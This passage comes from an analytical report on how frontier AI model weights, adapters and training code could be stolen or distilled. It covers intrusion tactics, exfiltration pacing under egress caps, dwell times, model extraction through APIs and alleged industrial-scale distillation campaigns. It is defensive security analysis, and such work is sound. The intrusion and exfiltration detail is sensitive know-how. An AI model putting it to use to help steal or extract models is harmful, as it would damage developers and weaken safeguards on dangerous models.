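That can happen with add-on weights, which engineers call adapters. A company can fine-tune a model by training two thin grids of numbers for each large one, instead of changing every number in the model. The program multiplies the thin grids together and adds the result to the large one. A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million numbers, while two thin grids of 8,192 by 16 have about 262,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, the adapter for a trillion-parameter model would be about 8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and a thief could copy it in eight days under the same cap.

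An adapter is useless without the model it belongs to, but if that model is public, a thief who steals the adapter can use everything its owner added. This matters for hosts such as Fireworks, whose customers often fine-tune open models. It isn't publicly known whether the incomplete weights taken from Fireworks included any adapters.

An older checkpoint is no smaller than the finished model, but it may be less well guarded. A thief with the preview of Mistral Large 4 would have lacked only its last three weeks of training. With Mistral's training code and enough processors, they might have been able to do similar training themselves, so the checkpoint and the code together would be worth more than either alone.

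A developer's smaller models can also be very capable, because it often trains them on the outputs of its larger ones. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in the AI newsletter Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had trained Sonnet this way. A smaller model with 100 billion parameters would take up 50 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so a thief could copy it in a tenth of the time needed for the trillion-parameter model, and it would be cheaper to run.

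### Weights without the code

A thief who has all the weights but nothing else has to write a program to run the model, and it must perform the same operations in the same order as the developer's. They also need the tokenizer, a table that links each numbered token to a piece of text. Developers usually store it in a separate file from the weights.

The weight file contains many clues to the model's design because it normally lists each grid's size and often a descriptive name for it. A grid of 128,000 by 8,192 suggests that the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and represents each with 8,192 numbers. If the same set of grids appears 80 times, the model probably has 80 layers. The sizes don't show other choices, such as the activation function, a simple formula that a layer applies between multiplications.

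Participants in an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, considered how hard it would be to fill such gaps for an unreleased model with no public documentation. One thought a thief could try the standard activation functions and see which gave the best test results. Another guessed that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. The second participant noted that getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from.

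Much of this range depends on how much the thief can learn from a wrong guess. Suppose the thief has to settle ten details, each with five plausible options. If the model's predictions improve with every correct choice, the thief can settle the details one at a time, with at most 50 tests. If the output is gibberish until all ten are right, the thief may have to try all 5^10, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Language models tolerate many small errors, so the first case is probably closer to the truth. The problem would be harder if the developer had invented one of the operations, because it wouldn't be among the thief's options.

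Even then, the upper estimate of one million person-years is hard to believe, because working out how to run a finished model shouldn't take more work than inventing it did. A developer with 2,000 technical staff puts in 10,000 person-years over five years, a hundredth of that estimate.

A thief will seldom have to start from the weights alone. An inference server needs both the weights and the code that runs them, and this code is small enough to get past almost any egress limit. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee also expects a thief who can take the weights to have taken many of the developer's methods. RAND's Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that missing details such as the architecture were "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That seems right for a model of ordinary design, but the inference code would matter much more for an unusual one.

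### Code without the weights

A thief who has only a developer's training code doesn't have a model, but can use the methods in the code to build many. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Anyone who had stolen this technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

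They also cite research on how much better methods are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of:

**2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8**

A rival that has 10,000 processors and methods a year out of date could therefore steal the latest methods and get the results it would otherwise need 28,000 processors to achieve. Someone with ten processors would get the effect of 28, which is far too few to train a frontier model. The thief also needs suitable data and engineers who can make the methods work on different machines.

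Stealing methods doesn't remove a rival's other disadvantages. The computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold per year, and the combined gain from computing and better methods has been about 14-fold per year. A rival a year behind in both would still have only a fifth of the leader's computing after stealing every method. At the combined rate of progress, it would be about seven months behind instead of twelve. This estimate is rough because it assumes that performance depends only on methods and computing.

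Some methods for improving a finished model require much less computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that they can be cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to an open model. RAND's point about computing, data and skilled staff therefore applies mainly to methods for training a model from scratch. Thieves can also sell a method they can't use themselves.

### Distillation

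A company can acquire some of a model's abilities without its code or weights. In distillation, it collects the model's answers to many requests and trains its own model on them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium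 subscriptions among teams of developers. They also say that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development.

The advisory lists the models and abilities that each company allegedly targeted. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The DeepSeek entry covers late 2024 to mid-2025 and concerns the training of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the period wrong.

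EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the totals below, which Anthropic published for its own models in its September report. The daily averages are those totals divided by the number of days in each period.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
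| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In February, Anthropic had already attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At four bytes per token, that is 0.6–1.6 TB of text, about as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. Some of that text would have been the companies' own requests, but the rest left Anthropic's servers as ordinary answers, which an egress limit has to allow.

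### How the accused responded

None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The website Claw Times reports that DeepSeek had previously said it trained V3 on material from the web and not on synthetic data generated by OpenAI. That statement doesn't cover R1 or Anthropic's models.

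A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, had answered the accusation about Kimi K3 in July, when a White House official first made it. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Xia's joke that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record, because Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. But Fable seems to have been in use earlier, since on 11 June the programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's apology for how it had handled safeguards when it deployed Fable 5 to users.

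Moonshot would then have had at least five weeks. That is too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but probably enough to add new data towards the end of training. Companies can also switch to a new source quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

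China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless, arguing that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had made a similar statement in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, since companies can distil their own models or open ones, but the fact that distillation is widespread doesn't support the denial.

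In July, researchers criticised the lack of evidence for the claim about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September advisory is more detailed, and Anthropic can count requests to its own service. Together, these sources make large-scale distillation likely. They are weaker evidence that distillation was the core of these companies' work, because outsiders can't see how much of the data went into each model or how much it helped. In February, Interconnects doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese models' abilities.

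### How a distilled model differs from stolen weights

A thief with the weights has the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to test, while a company that distils the model gets only some of the abilities it asks about. According to Interconnects, data from a strong model can greatly improve a student model in some areas, but researchers have also seen it unexpectedly make the student worse.

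The company also has to supply the student model and much of the computing. Current models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and Interconnects notes that generating the attempts accounts for most of the cost. DeepSeek's spending also suggests that distillation doesn't make frontier development cheap. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for V3's final training run, but the American agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

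A developer can interfere with distillation while it is happening, but can't do anything similar once someone else is running its weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful for training. EconoTimes reports that in October, Anthropic said early results showed its safeguards left distillers with 90–99% less data.

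Stolen weights would also be better for distillation than an API. In its original form, distillation trains a student model to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Developers don't normally give customers all those probabilities, so a distiller has to learn mainly from the tokens the teacher chose. A thief could get the full set for any text, without paying for access or risking a ban. Stolen weights can therefore help a rival build its own models, even if it never offers the stolen one to anyone.

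### How quickly the value fades

Stolen weights are worth most while nothing similar is available for free. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was about three months behind the best public closed models in benchmark scores, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If that gap persists, a thief who gets into a developer's servers on the day it releases a model has about 90 days before an open model catches up. If copying the weights takes 50 days, the thief has about 40 days left to use them before that happens.

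The gap varies by ability. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, so a thief interested in hacking would have roughly twice as long.

An unreleased model would stay valuable for longer. If a developer uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, a thief who copies it at the start is seven months ahead of the open models. Banerjee thinks theft makes most sense in this case, if the model also speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's hypothetical example, the model makes research five times as fast, so seven months with it would produce 35 months' worth of research. The thief could keep using the results after the model was out of date. The thief would need enough processors to run both the model and the experiments, so this applies mainly to a large developer or a state.

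It is harder to say how quickly know-how loses value. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, an innovation may give its owner an advantage for a few weeks or for years, depending on how soon something better replaces it or someone else has the same idea. If the owner publishes it, the advantage disappears almost at once.

### Are the weights worth stealing?

Banerjee doubts that weights would be very profitable for a thief. A state that offered a stolen model to the public would have to compete with the original developer, which has more processors and lower costs. The thief would learn the architecture but few of the training methods, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents. Other states might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee is unsure because open models are close behind.

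Nevo made the opposite case to Rodriguez and Harris in August 2024. He said a thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in development costs and might gain years. The thief can also use the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safety training. Nevo was most worried about misuse. If a model could help someone do something terrible, he said, it would still be dangerous after the developer had released a better one.

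The cost of training a model is a poor measure of what a thief gains by stealing it. A thief who can download an open model three months behind the stolen one gains only the difference between the two. Nevo's "years" therefore seem too long for a public model in December 2026, at least for a thief who can use open models.

His argument about misuse is stronger, but it also depends on what is freely available. If an open model can do the same harm three months later, the theft brings the danger forward by three months. That could be serious if defenders needed the time to prepare. If open-weight developers held back their most dangerous models, stolen weights could remain more dangerous than any open model for years.

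Banerjee's argument about selling access fits what criminals do, since those who resell access to models would rather steal a key and let the victim pay for the computing. But a state may want a model for its own analysts or hackers and not care whether it makes money. A rival developer could also use the stolen model to train its own, which Banerjee doesn't consider.

The distillation campaigns are evidence that small leads matter to rival developers. If the accusations are true, companies with strong models of their own went to considerable trouble to get other models' answers. They would presumably value the weights even more. But as long as they can get enough from the answers, they have less reason to risk a break-in.

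Distillation may also be one reason open models are only three months behind. If so, and if safeguards against it like Anthropic's keep working, the gap will widen. A stolen model would stay ahead of open models for longer, and rivals who could no longer distil frontier models would have more reason to steal them.

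## Which intrusion tactics carry over from code to weights

Intruders have been stealing source code for well over a decade, and a thief could reuse some of their tactics to steal frontier weights. The table below sorts the main tactics by how well they would carry over. Known incidents show what most of these tactics have achieved against code. Their value against weights is mostly a judgement based on how developers store and run models, although the Fireworks case provides some direct evidence.

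| Tactic | Against code | Against weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carry over directly* | | | |
| Deceptive messages and calls | Get an employee's login | The same | Incidents at many kinds of company |
| Stolen credentials | Opened repositories at Meta and 1Password | Open office systems, sometimes AI machines | Incidents, including Fireworks |
| Unpatched software | Gave a way into F5, according to press sources | A way into the network | Incidents for code, inference for weights |
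| Poisoned packages | Reached developers at Mistral and GitHub | Reach the same laptops, which should hold no weights | Incidents for code, inference for weights |
| Recruited insiders | Can copy code or pass on methods | A few can copy weights, the rest offer a foothold | A US indictment, expert judgement |
| *Need adapting* | | | |
| Moving between systems | Led from one employee to the code system | Has to continue into the cluster | Incidents for code, Fireworks for AI machines |
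| Gathering data in bulk | Took thousands of repositories from GitHub | Means reading one huge file or many pieces | Incidents for code, inference for weights |
| Pacing the removal | Seldom needed | Essential under an egress limit | Arithmetic |
| Staying hidden | Lasted over a year at some companies | Has to work on servers with one predictable job | Incidents for code, inference for weights |
| *Lose most of their use* | | | |
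| Copying from laptops | Can yield a whole repository | Yields nothing if weights stay on servers | RAND's SL2 rule |
| Watching screens | Can yield code and diagrams | Yields passwords at most | Tests in offices, arithmetic |
| Drawing out secrets in talk | Can yield methods | Yields names and system layouts | Expert judgement |
| *Matter more for weights* | | | |
| Attacking machine-learning software | One of many routes to code | A route to machines where weights are readable | Expert judgement, very uncertain |
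| Attacking accelerators | Little use | May expose weights in memory | Expert judgement |
| Exploiting model interfaces | Little use, except through coding assistants | Yields a small part of the weights, or an imitation | Published research, accusations of distillation |

### Getting a foothold

An intruder is likely to enter first through a laptop or an internet-facing server, and seldom through the machine that holds the target. People who work with weights read email and install packages like everyone else, so the same tactics can get an intruder into the company whether the target is code or weights.

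The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that several of these tactics, including deceptive messages, exposed credentials and compromised software packages, are feasible even for amateurs (OC1). They succeed mainly because people and companies make mistakes, so the attacker needs little technical skill.

In Mandiant's figures for 2025, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 32% of intrusions, which suggests that defenders should look there first. Deceptive phone calls accounted for 11%, access left by an earlier intruder for 10% and deceptive emails for only 6%. A caller might persuade an IT help desk to reset an employee's login, and the company's records would then show a reset followed by a sign-in from a new device.

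The unpatched software may be on a computer the company doesn't own. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

Attackers can also collect credentials first and choose a target later. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a hacker who took more than 50,000 secrets, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations, including SoftBank and Harvard University. The campaign targeted servers running Node.js, a common program for web services. An attacker with such a collection could search it for AI developers' credentials, then decide whether to go after code or weights.

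Recruiting insiders carries over less well. Suppose 1,000 engineers at a company can read the code, but only 50 of them can copy the weights. Recruiting any of the 1,000 provides access to the code, but a randomly chosen engineer has only a 1 in 20 chance of being able to copy the weights. Recruiters don't choose at random, but a company can watch 50 people more closely than 1,000. Recruitment still carries over because even an employee without access to the weights can provide a foothold.

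### Moving, collecting and hiding

An intruder who compromises an engineer's laptop can often steal source code from it, since the laptop usually has a copy of the repository. To reach weights, the intruder normally has to get from the office network into a cluster that fewer accounts can access.

In the nearest public example, the second intrusion at Fireworks, the intruders ran an unauthorised workload on development machines. A defender can look for this by comparing the jobs running on a cluster with the jobs staff submitted. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, needs especially strong protection because someone who controls it may be able to run software on any machine in the cluster. Mandiant similarly advises companies to place their strictest access limits on the platforms that manage virtual computers.

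Reading data in bulk is also less unusual for weights than for code. An engineer who downloads hundreds of repositories in an hour stands out, but servers routinely read complete sets of weights because they have to load a model before running it. If each of the 6,250 running copies in the earlier example restarts once a week, the fleet loads the full weights almost 900 times a day. One more read would hardly stand out by its size, so the defender has to check which program is reading the weights and where it is sending them.

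Thieves have seldom needed to pace the transfer of stolen source code, but under a tight limit on outbound data, the success of a weight theft may depend on pacing.

Hiding may be harder on an inference server than in an office network. The compression study described earlier, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), points out that such a server only takes in requests and sends out answers in a consistent format, which makes unusual traffic easier to recognise. However, the computing power a model uses varies a lot from request to request, and that variation could hide an intruder's activity. The Brickstorm hackers avoided monitoring by hiding on network equipment, but weights don't pass through a company's office routers, so a weight thief would have to leave such hiding places at some point.

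### Laptops, screens and conversation

Copying files from laptops won't yield weights if the developer follows RAND's rule of keeping them on servers. The rule matters most for smaller files, such as a 35 GB model like Miqu or an 8 GB adapter, because they fit easily on a laptop and a researcher might put one there for convenience.

Watching screens works well for short secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers tried to pick up sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered sensitive information of any kind, so it doesn't show how often a visitor would see something as valuable as a training method.

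Filming a screen is far too slow for stealing weights. A screen with 50 lines of 40 characters shows 2,000 characters, so at one byte per character, a 500 GB file would fill 250 million screens. A camera recording one screen per second would need almost eight years, and an employee would have to display the file for all that time.

Conversation and looking over an engineer's shoulder also can't deliver the weights themselves, but they can help a thief get a foothold. A friendly stranger at a conference might learn who has access to the weights or which outside company hosts the machines, and someone looking over an engineer's shoulder might see a password.

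### Model software, processors and interfaces

The programs that load and run a model have to work on machines where its weights are readable. By exploiting a flaw in one of those programs, an intruder might reach the weights without going through the office network. The same flaw on a researcher's machine might expose code, but there are many easier ways to steal code.

It is hard to say how common such flaws will be. Most of RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect AI infrastructure to be more vulnerable than older kinds because it is so new. Criminals are also taking an interest, and Google's researchers, quoted by Greig, expect them to exploit flaws in the software that directs requests to different models.

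Accelerators, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic, hold the weights in their memory while the model runs. They don't normally hold the company's source code, so attacking them is mainly useful for stealing weights. One defence is secure boot, which lets a processor start only with software that its maker has signed. Brown and colleagues note that some Nvidia processors have it but not every inference server uses it. Secure boot also checks software only at startup, so it may not stop an intruder who later exploits a flaw in approved software.

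An attacker can also try to learn about a model's weights from its answers, which is called model extraction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have recovered one of the large grids of numbers inside OpenAI models through ordinary API access. In the earlier example, that grid would be 128,000 by 8,192, or about a billion numbers, so stealing it would give the attacker only 0.1% of a trillion-parameter model's weights. Experts disagreed widely about how plausible such attacks were.

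Distillation takes more of a model's abilities but none of its weights, and flaws in the interface can make it cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found such a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move one model's reasoning traces (the working it writes out before it answers) to another model. Distillation has no close equivalent for ordinary software, because a customer who sends requests to a web service learns little about how its code is written.

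Some attacks on AI tools threaten code more than weights, because a coding assistant may have access to a company's repositories but has no reason to access its weight files. CamoLeak, for example, could extract private code through a coding assistant. Mandiant also found a credential-stealing program that checks infected computers for AI tools and prompts any it finds to search for configuration files.

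### One foothold, two targets

Suppose a developer's main model takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The developer keeps the weights off laptops, requires a second person to approve access to them, and stores them in a research cluster that can send out at most 10 GB per day. A poisoned package has just run on the laptop of an engineer who writes software for the cluster but can't read the weights. The table shows how an intruder would move from that laptop towards each target.

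| Stage | Towards the code | Towards the weights | What a defender could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The package collects keys saved on the laptop | The same | A new package reading key files and contacting an unknown address |
| Login | The keys open the repositories | The keys open the repositories but not the weight storage | A sign-in from an unfamiliar device |
| Crossing | Not needed | The intruder looks for an account or program that can read the weights | Unusual searches, or an access request nobody expected |
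| Collecting | The intruder copies 5 GB of repositories | The intruder reads 500 GB inside the cluster | Mass downloads of code, or an unfamiliar program reading weights |
| Removal | 40 seconds at 1 Gbit/s | At least 50 days under the cap | Little for code. For weights, traffic close to the cap day after day |
| Afterwards | The intruder may return for new code | The intruder has a complete copy but may want the next model | Further sign-ins |

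After logging in, a code thief only needs to copy the repositories, but a weight thief still has to get hold of someone else's access or find a way to change what runs on the cluster. A developer can put much of its defence at this stage. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI requires several people to approve both access to unreleased weights and changes to its infrastructure. It also uses private network links for those weights, restricts outgoing traffic, and has detection controls that it doesn't describe. This is OpenAI's own account and concerns unreleased models, so the weights of models already serving customers may be protected differently.

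Decoys, which RAND calls honeypots and recommends at SL3, are useful here too. A developer could place a fake key in the repository that appears to open the weight storage. No employee has a reason to use it, so any attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. But a thief who only wants code may copy the key without trying it.

A simple calculation shows what the longer path costs the thief. Suppose the defender has a 20% chance of noticing the intruder at each stage before removal, and a 1% chance on each day of a 50-day transfer. Removing the code takes too little time to matter. The intruder's chances of finishing unnoticed are:

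**code: 0.8^3 ≈ 51%**

**weights: 0.8^4 × 0.99^50 ≈ 25%**

Without the cap, an attacker could transfer the weights out in about an hour, and the second figure would rise to 41%. The percentages are invented, but they show that the extra stage and the long transfer each help the defender.

They also assume that the stages are independent. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, 25% would get past two layers, about 6% past four and 0.4% past eight. But layers that one administrator's account can switch off count as a single layer. The researchers who reached OpenAI's code got from a public forum to an internal repository because each service accepted a login from the one before.

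### How long a thief has to stay

Dwell time hardly limits a code thief, who can copy everything within a day. For a weight thief under a cap, it may determine how much of the file gets out. The next table compares three published dwell times with three caps. The dwell times are Mandiant's 2025 median for all intrusions (14 days), its median for espionage (122 days), and the average for Brickstorm (393 days). The lowest cap is the one calculated earlier from RAND's suggestion for SL4.

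| Daily cap | Share of a 500 GB file out in 14 days | In 122 days | In 393 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 MB | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| 1 GB | 2.8% | 24% | 79% |
| 10 GB | 28% | All of it, after 50 days | All of it, after 50 days |

The table assumes that the thief starts the transfer on the first day and uses the whole allowance, which favors the thief. The dwell times also come mainly from intruders who weren't sending out gigabytes every day. But Mandiant's figures include only discovered intrusions, so the most successful intruders may have stayed longer.

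A cap of 10 GB per day would probably stop most criminals from getting a complete copy, but not a patient intelligence service. At 1 GB per day, even an intruder who stayed for Brickstorm's average dwell time would get only part of the file, unless they compressed it first.

The model may also become outdated during the transfer. If a developer replaces its main model every 120 days, a thief has to copy more than 4 GB per day to finish a 500 GB file before the replacement arrives. Pieces of the old and new models can't be combined, so a slower thief would have to keep copying the old file, if the developer still stored it, and would end up with an outdated model.

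Stealing a model may take much less time if the service sends out much more than text. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, a thief would need 6,000 days to move an uncompressed model the size of GPT-4 out of a service that sends only text. If each user also received an image and half an hour of speech per day, it would take about six days. Adding half an hour of video would reduce that to less than four hours. They suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that assemble images and sound, so that the language model's servers need to send out only text.

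Short thefts leave defenders little time to react. Mandiant found that criminals who specialise in breaking in now hand their access to other groups in a median of 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. It advises treating even a routine malware alert as a sign that a second intruder may be on the way. Responding the next morning may be too late for code or for weights without a cap on outbound data, but with a tight cap the defender can still stop almost all of the transfer.

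An intruder may stay after copying everything, for example to prepare later operations. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns of BRICKSTORM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the Brickstorm hackers never reused the internet addresses from which they controlled their malware, so blocking the addresses from one break-in would not have stopped the next. A weight thief, unlike a code thief, has nothing new to take until the developer finishes another model, and could stay almost inactive until then.

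Logs of the break-in can also expire while an intruder waits. Mandiant says that keeping logs for the standard 90 days leaves a company unable to see how a long-term intruder got in. When a developer releases a new model every 120 days, an intruder who broke in just after one release could steal the next after those logs had been deleted. Keeping logs longer would help against espionage and against North Koreans working under false identities, which Mandiant says account for much of the recent rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days.

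There is some evidence that intruders can remain for months in systems that run models. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole customers' prompts for months from three inference hosts that received requests through OpenRouter. Prompts take up far less space than weights, so the thefts don't show that someone could move a large model for months without being noticed. But they do suggest that the short median dwell time is a poor guide to how long intruders stay in these companies' systems.

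### Does code theft come first?

Treating code theft and weight theft as separate problems would be a mistake if intruders steal code first and use it to reach weights. The best argument for expecting this is that repositories often contain credentials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a figure from the 2024 plan that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub contain an unprotected secret. At that rate, a repository with 100,000 changes would include 550 such changes. Many of the secrets would no longer work or would open nothing important, and a careful company would find and remove most of the rest, but one working secret could be enough for a thief to reach the weights.

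Mandiant describes intruders who broke into online software providers, stole access keys written into their programs, and used the keys to take large amounts of data from the providers' customers. An AI developer's code repository might similarly contain a key to its checkpoint storage.

Code can also reveal how a cluster works, including where the developer stores checkpoints, which programs may read them and what the monitoring is designed to detect. RAND recommends treating the details of the system that protects weights as sensitive at SL4, which implies that an attacker could benefit from knowing them. With a copy of the code, an intruder can look for flaws on their own computers, as the researchers did with the software behind OpenAI's forum, without risking discovery inside the company's network.

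However, weights have got out without any known theft of code. Researchers approved by Meta and an employee of a Mistral customer already had copies of the models they leaked. The first intruder at Fireworks used internal credentials, and nothing public suggests that those came from stolen source code. An employee who can copy weights doesn't need the code repository either.

Stealing code first also risks alerting the developer, which can then replace its keys, check who has access to the weights and look more closely at outgoing traffic. A thief who wants only the weights might use an engineer's account to read a few files rather than copy thousands of repositories. No known theft of code from an AI developer has led to a confirmed theft of its weights, but for the reasons given earlier, the public might not know if one had.

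The value of the code also depends on the defence. Knowing that a cable can carry only 68 MB per day doesn't make it carry more, and a rule that two people must approve access still works when the thief has read it. Suppose the stolen code halves the chance of being noticed while crossing into the cluster and collecting the weights, from 20% to 10% at each stage. In the earlier example, the thief's chance of success rises from 25% to 31%:

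**0.8^2 × 0.9^2 × 0.99^50 ≈ 31%**

Without the cap, it would rise from 41% to 52%. A working key could have a much larger effect, especially if it opened a backup outside the capped cluster, because the thief could then bypass the cluster.

Code theft is a plausible and sometimes very useful step towards weight theft, but not a necessary one. A developer whose code has been stolen should replace every key in its repositories, including old ones it believes nobody uses, and check whether any of them gave access to stored weights. It should also assume that the thief knows the layout of the cluster, which is much harder to change than a key.
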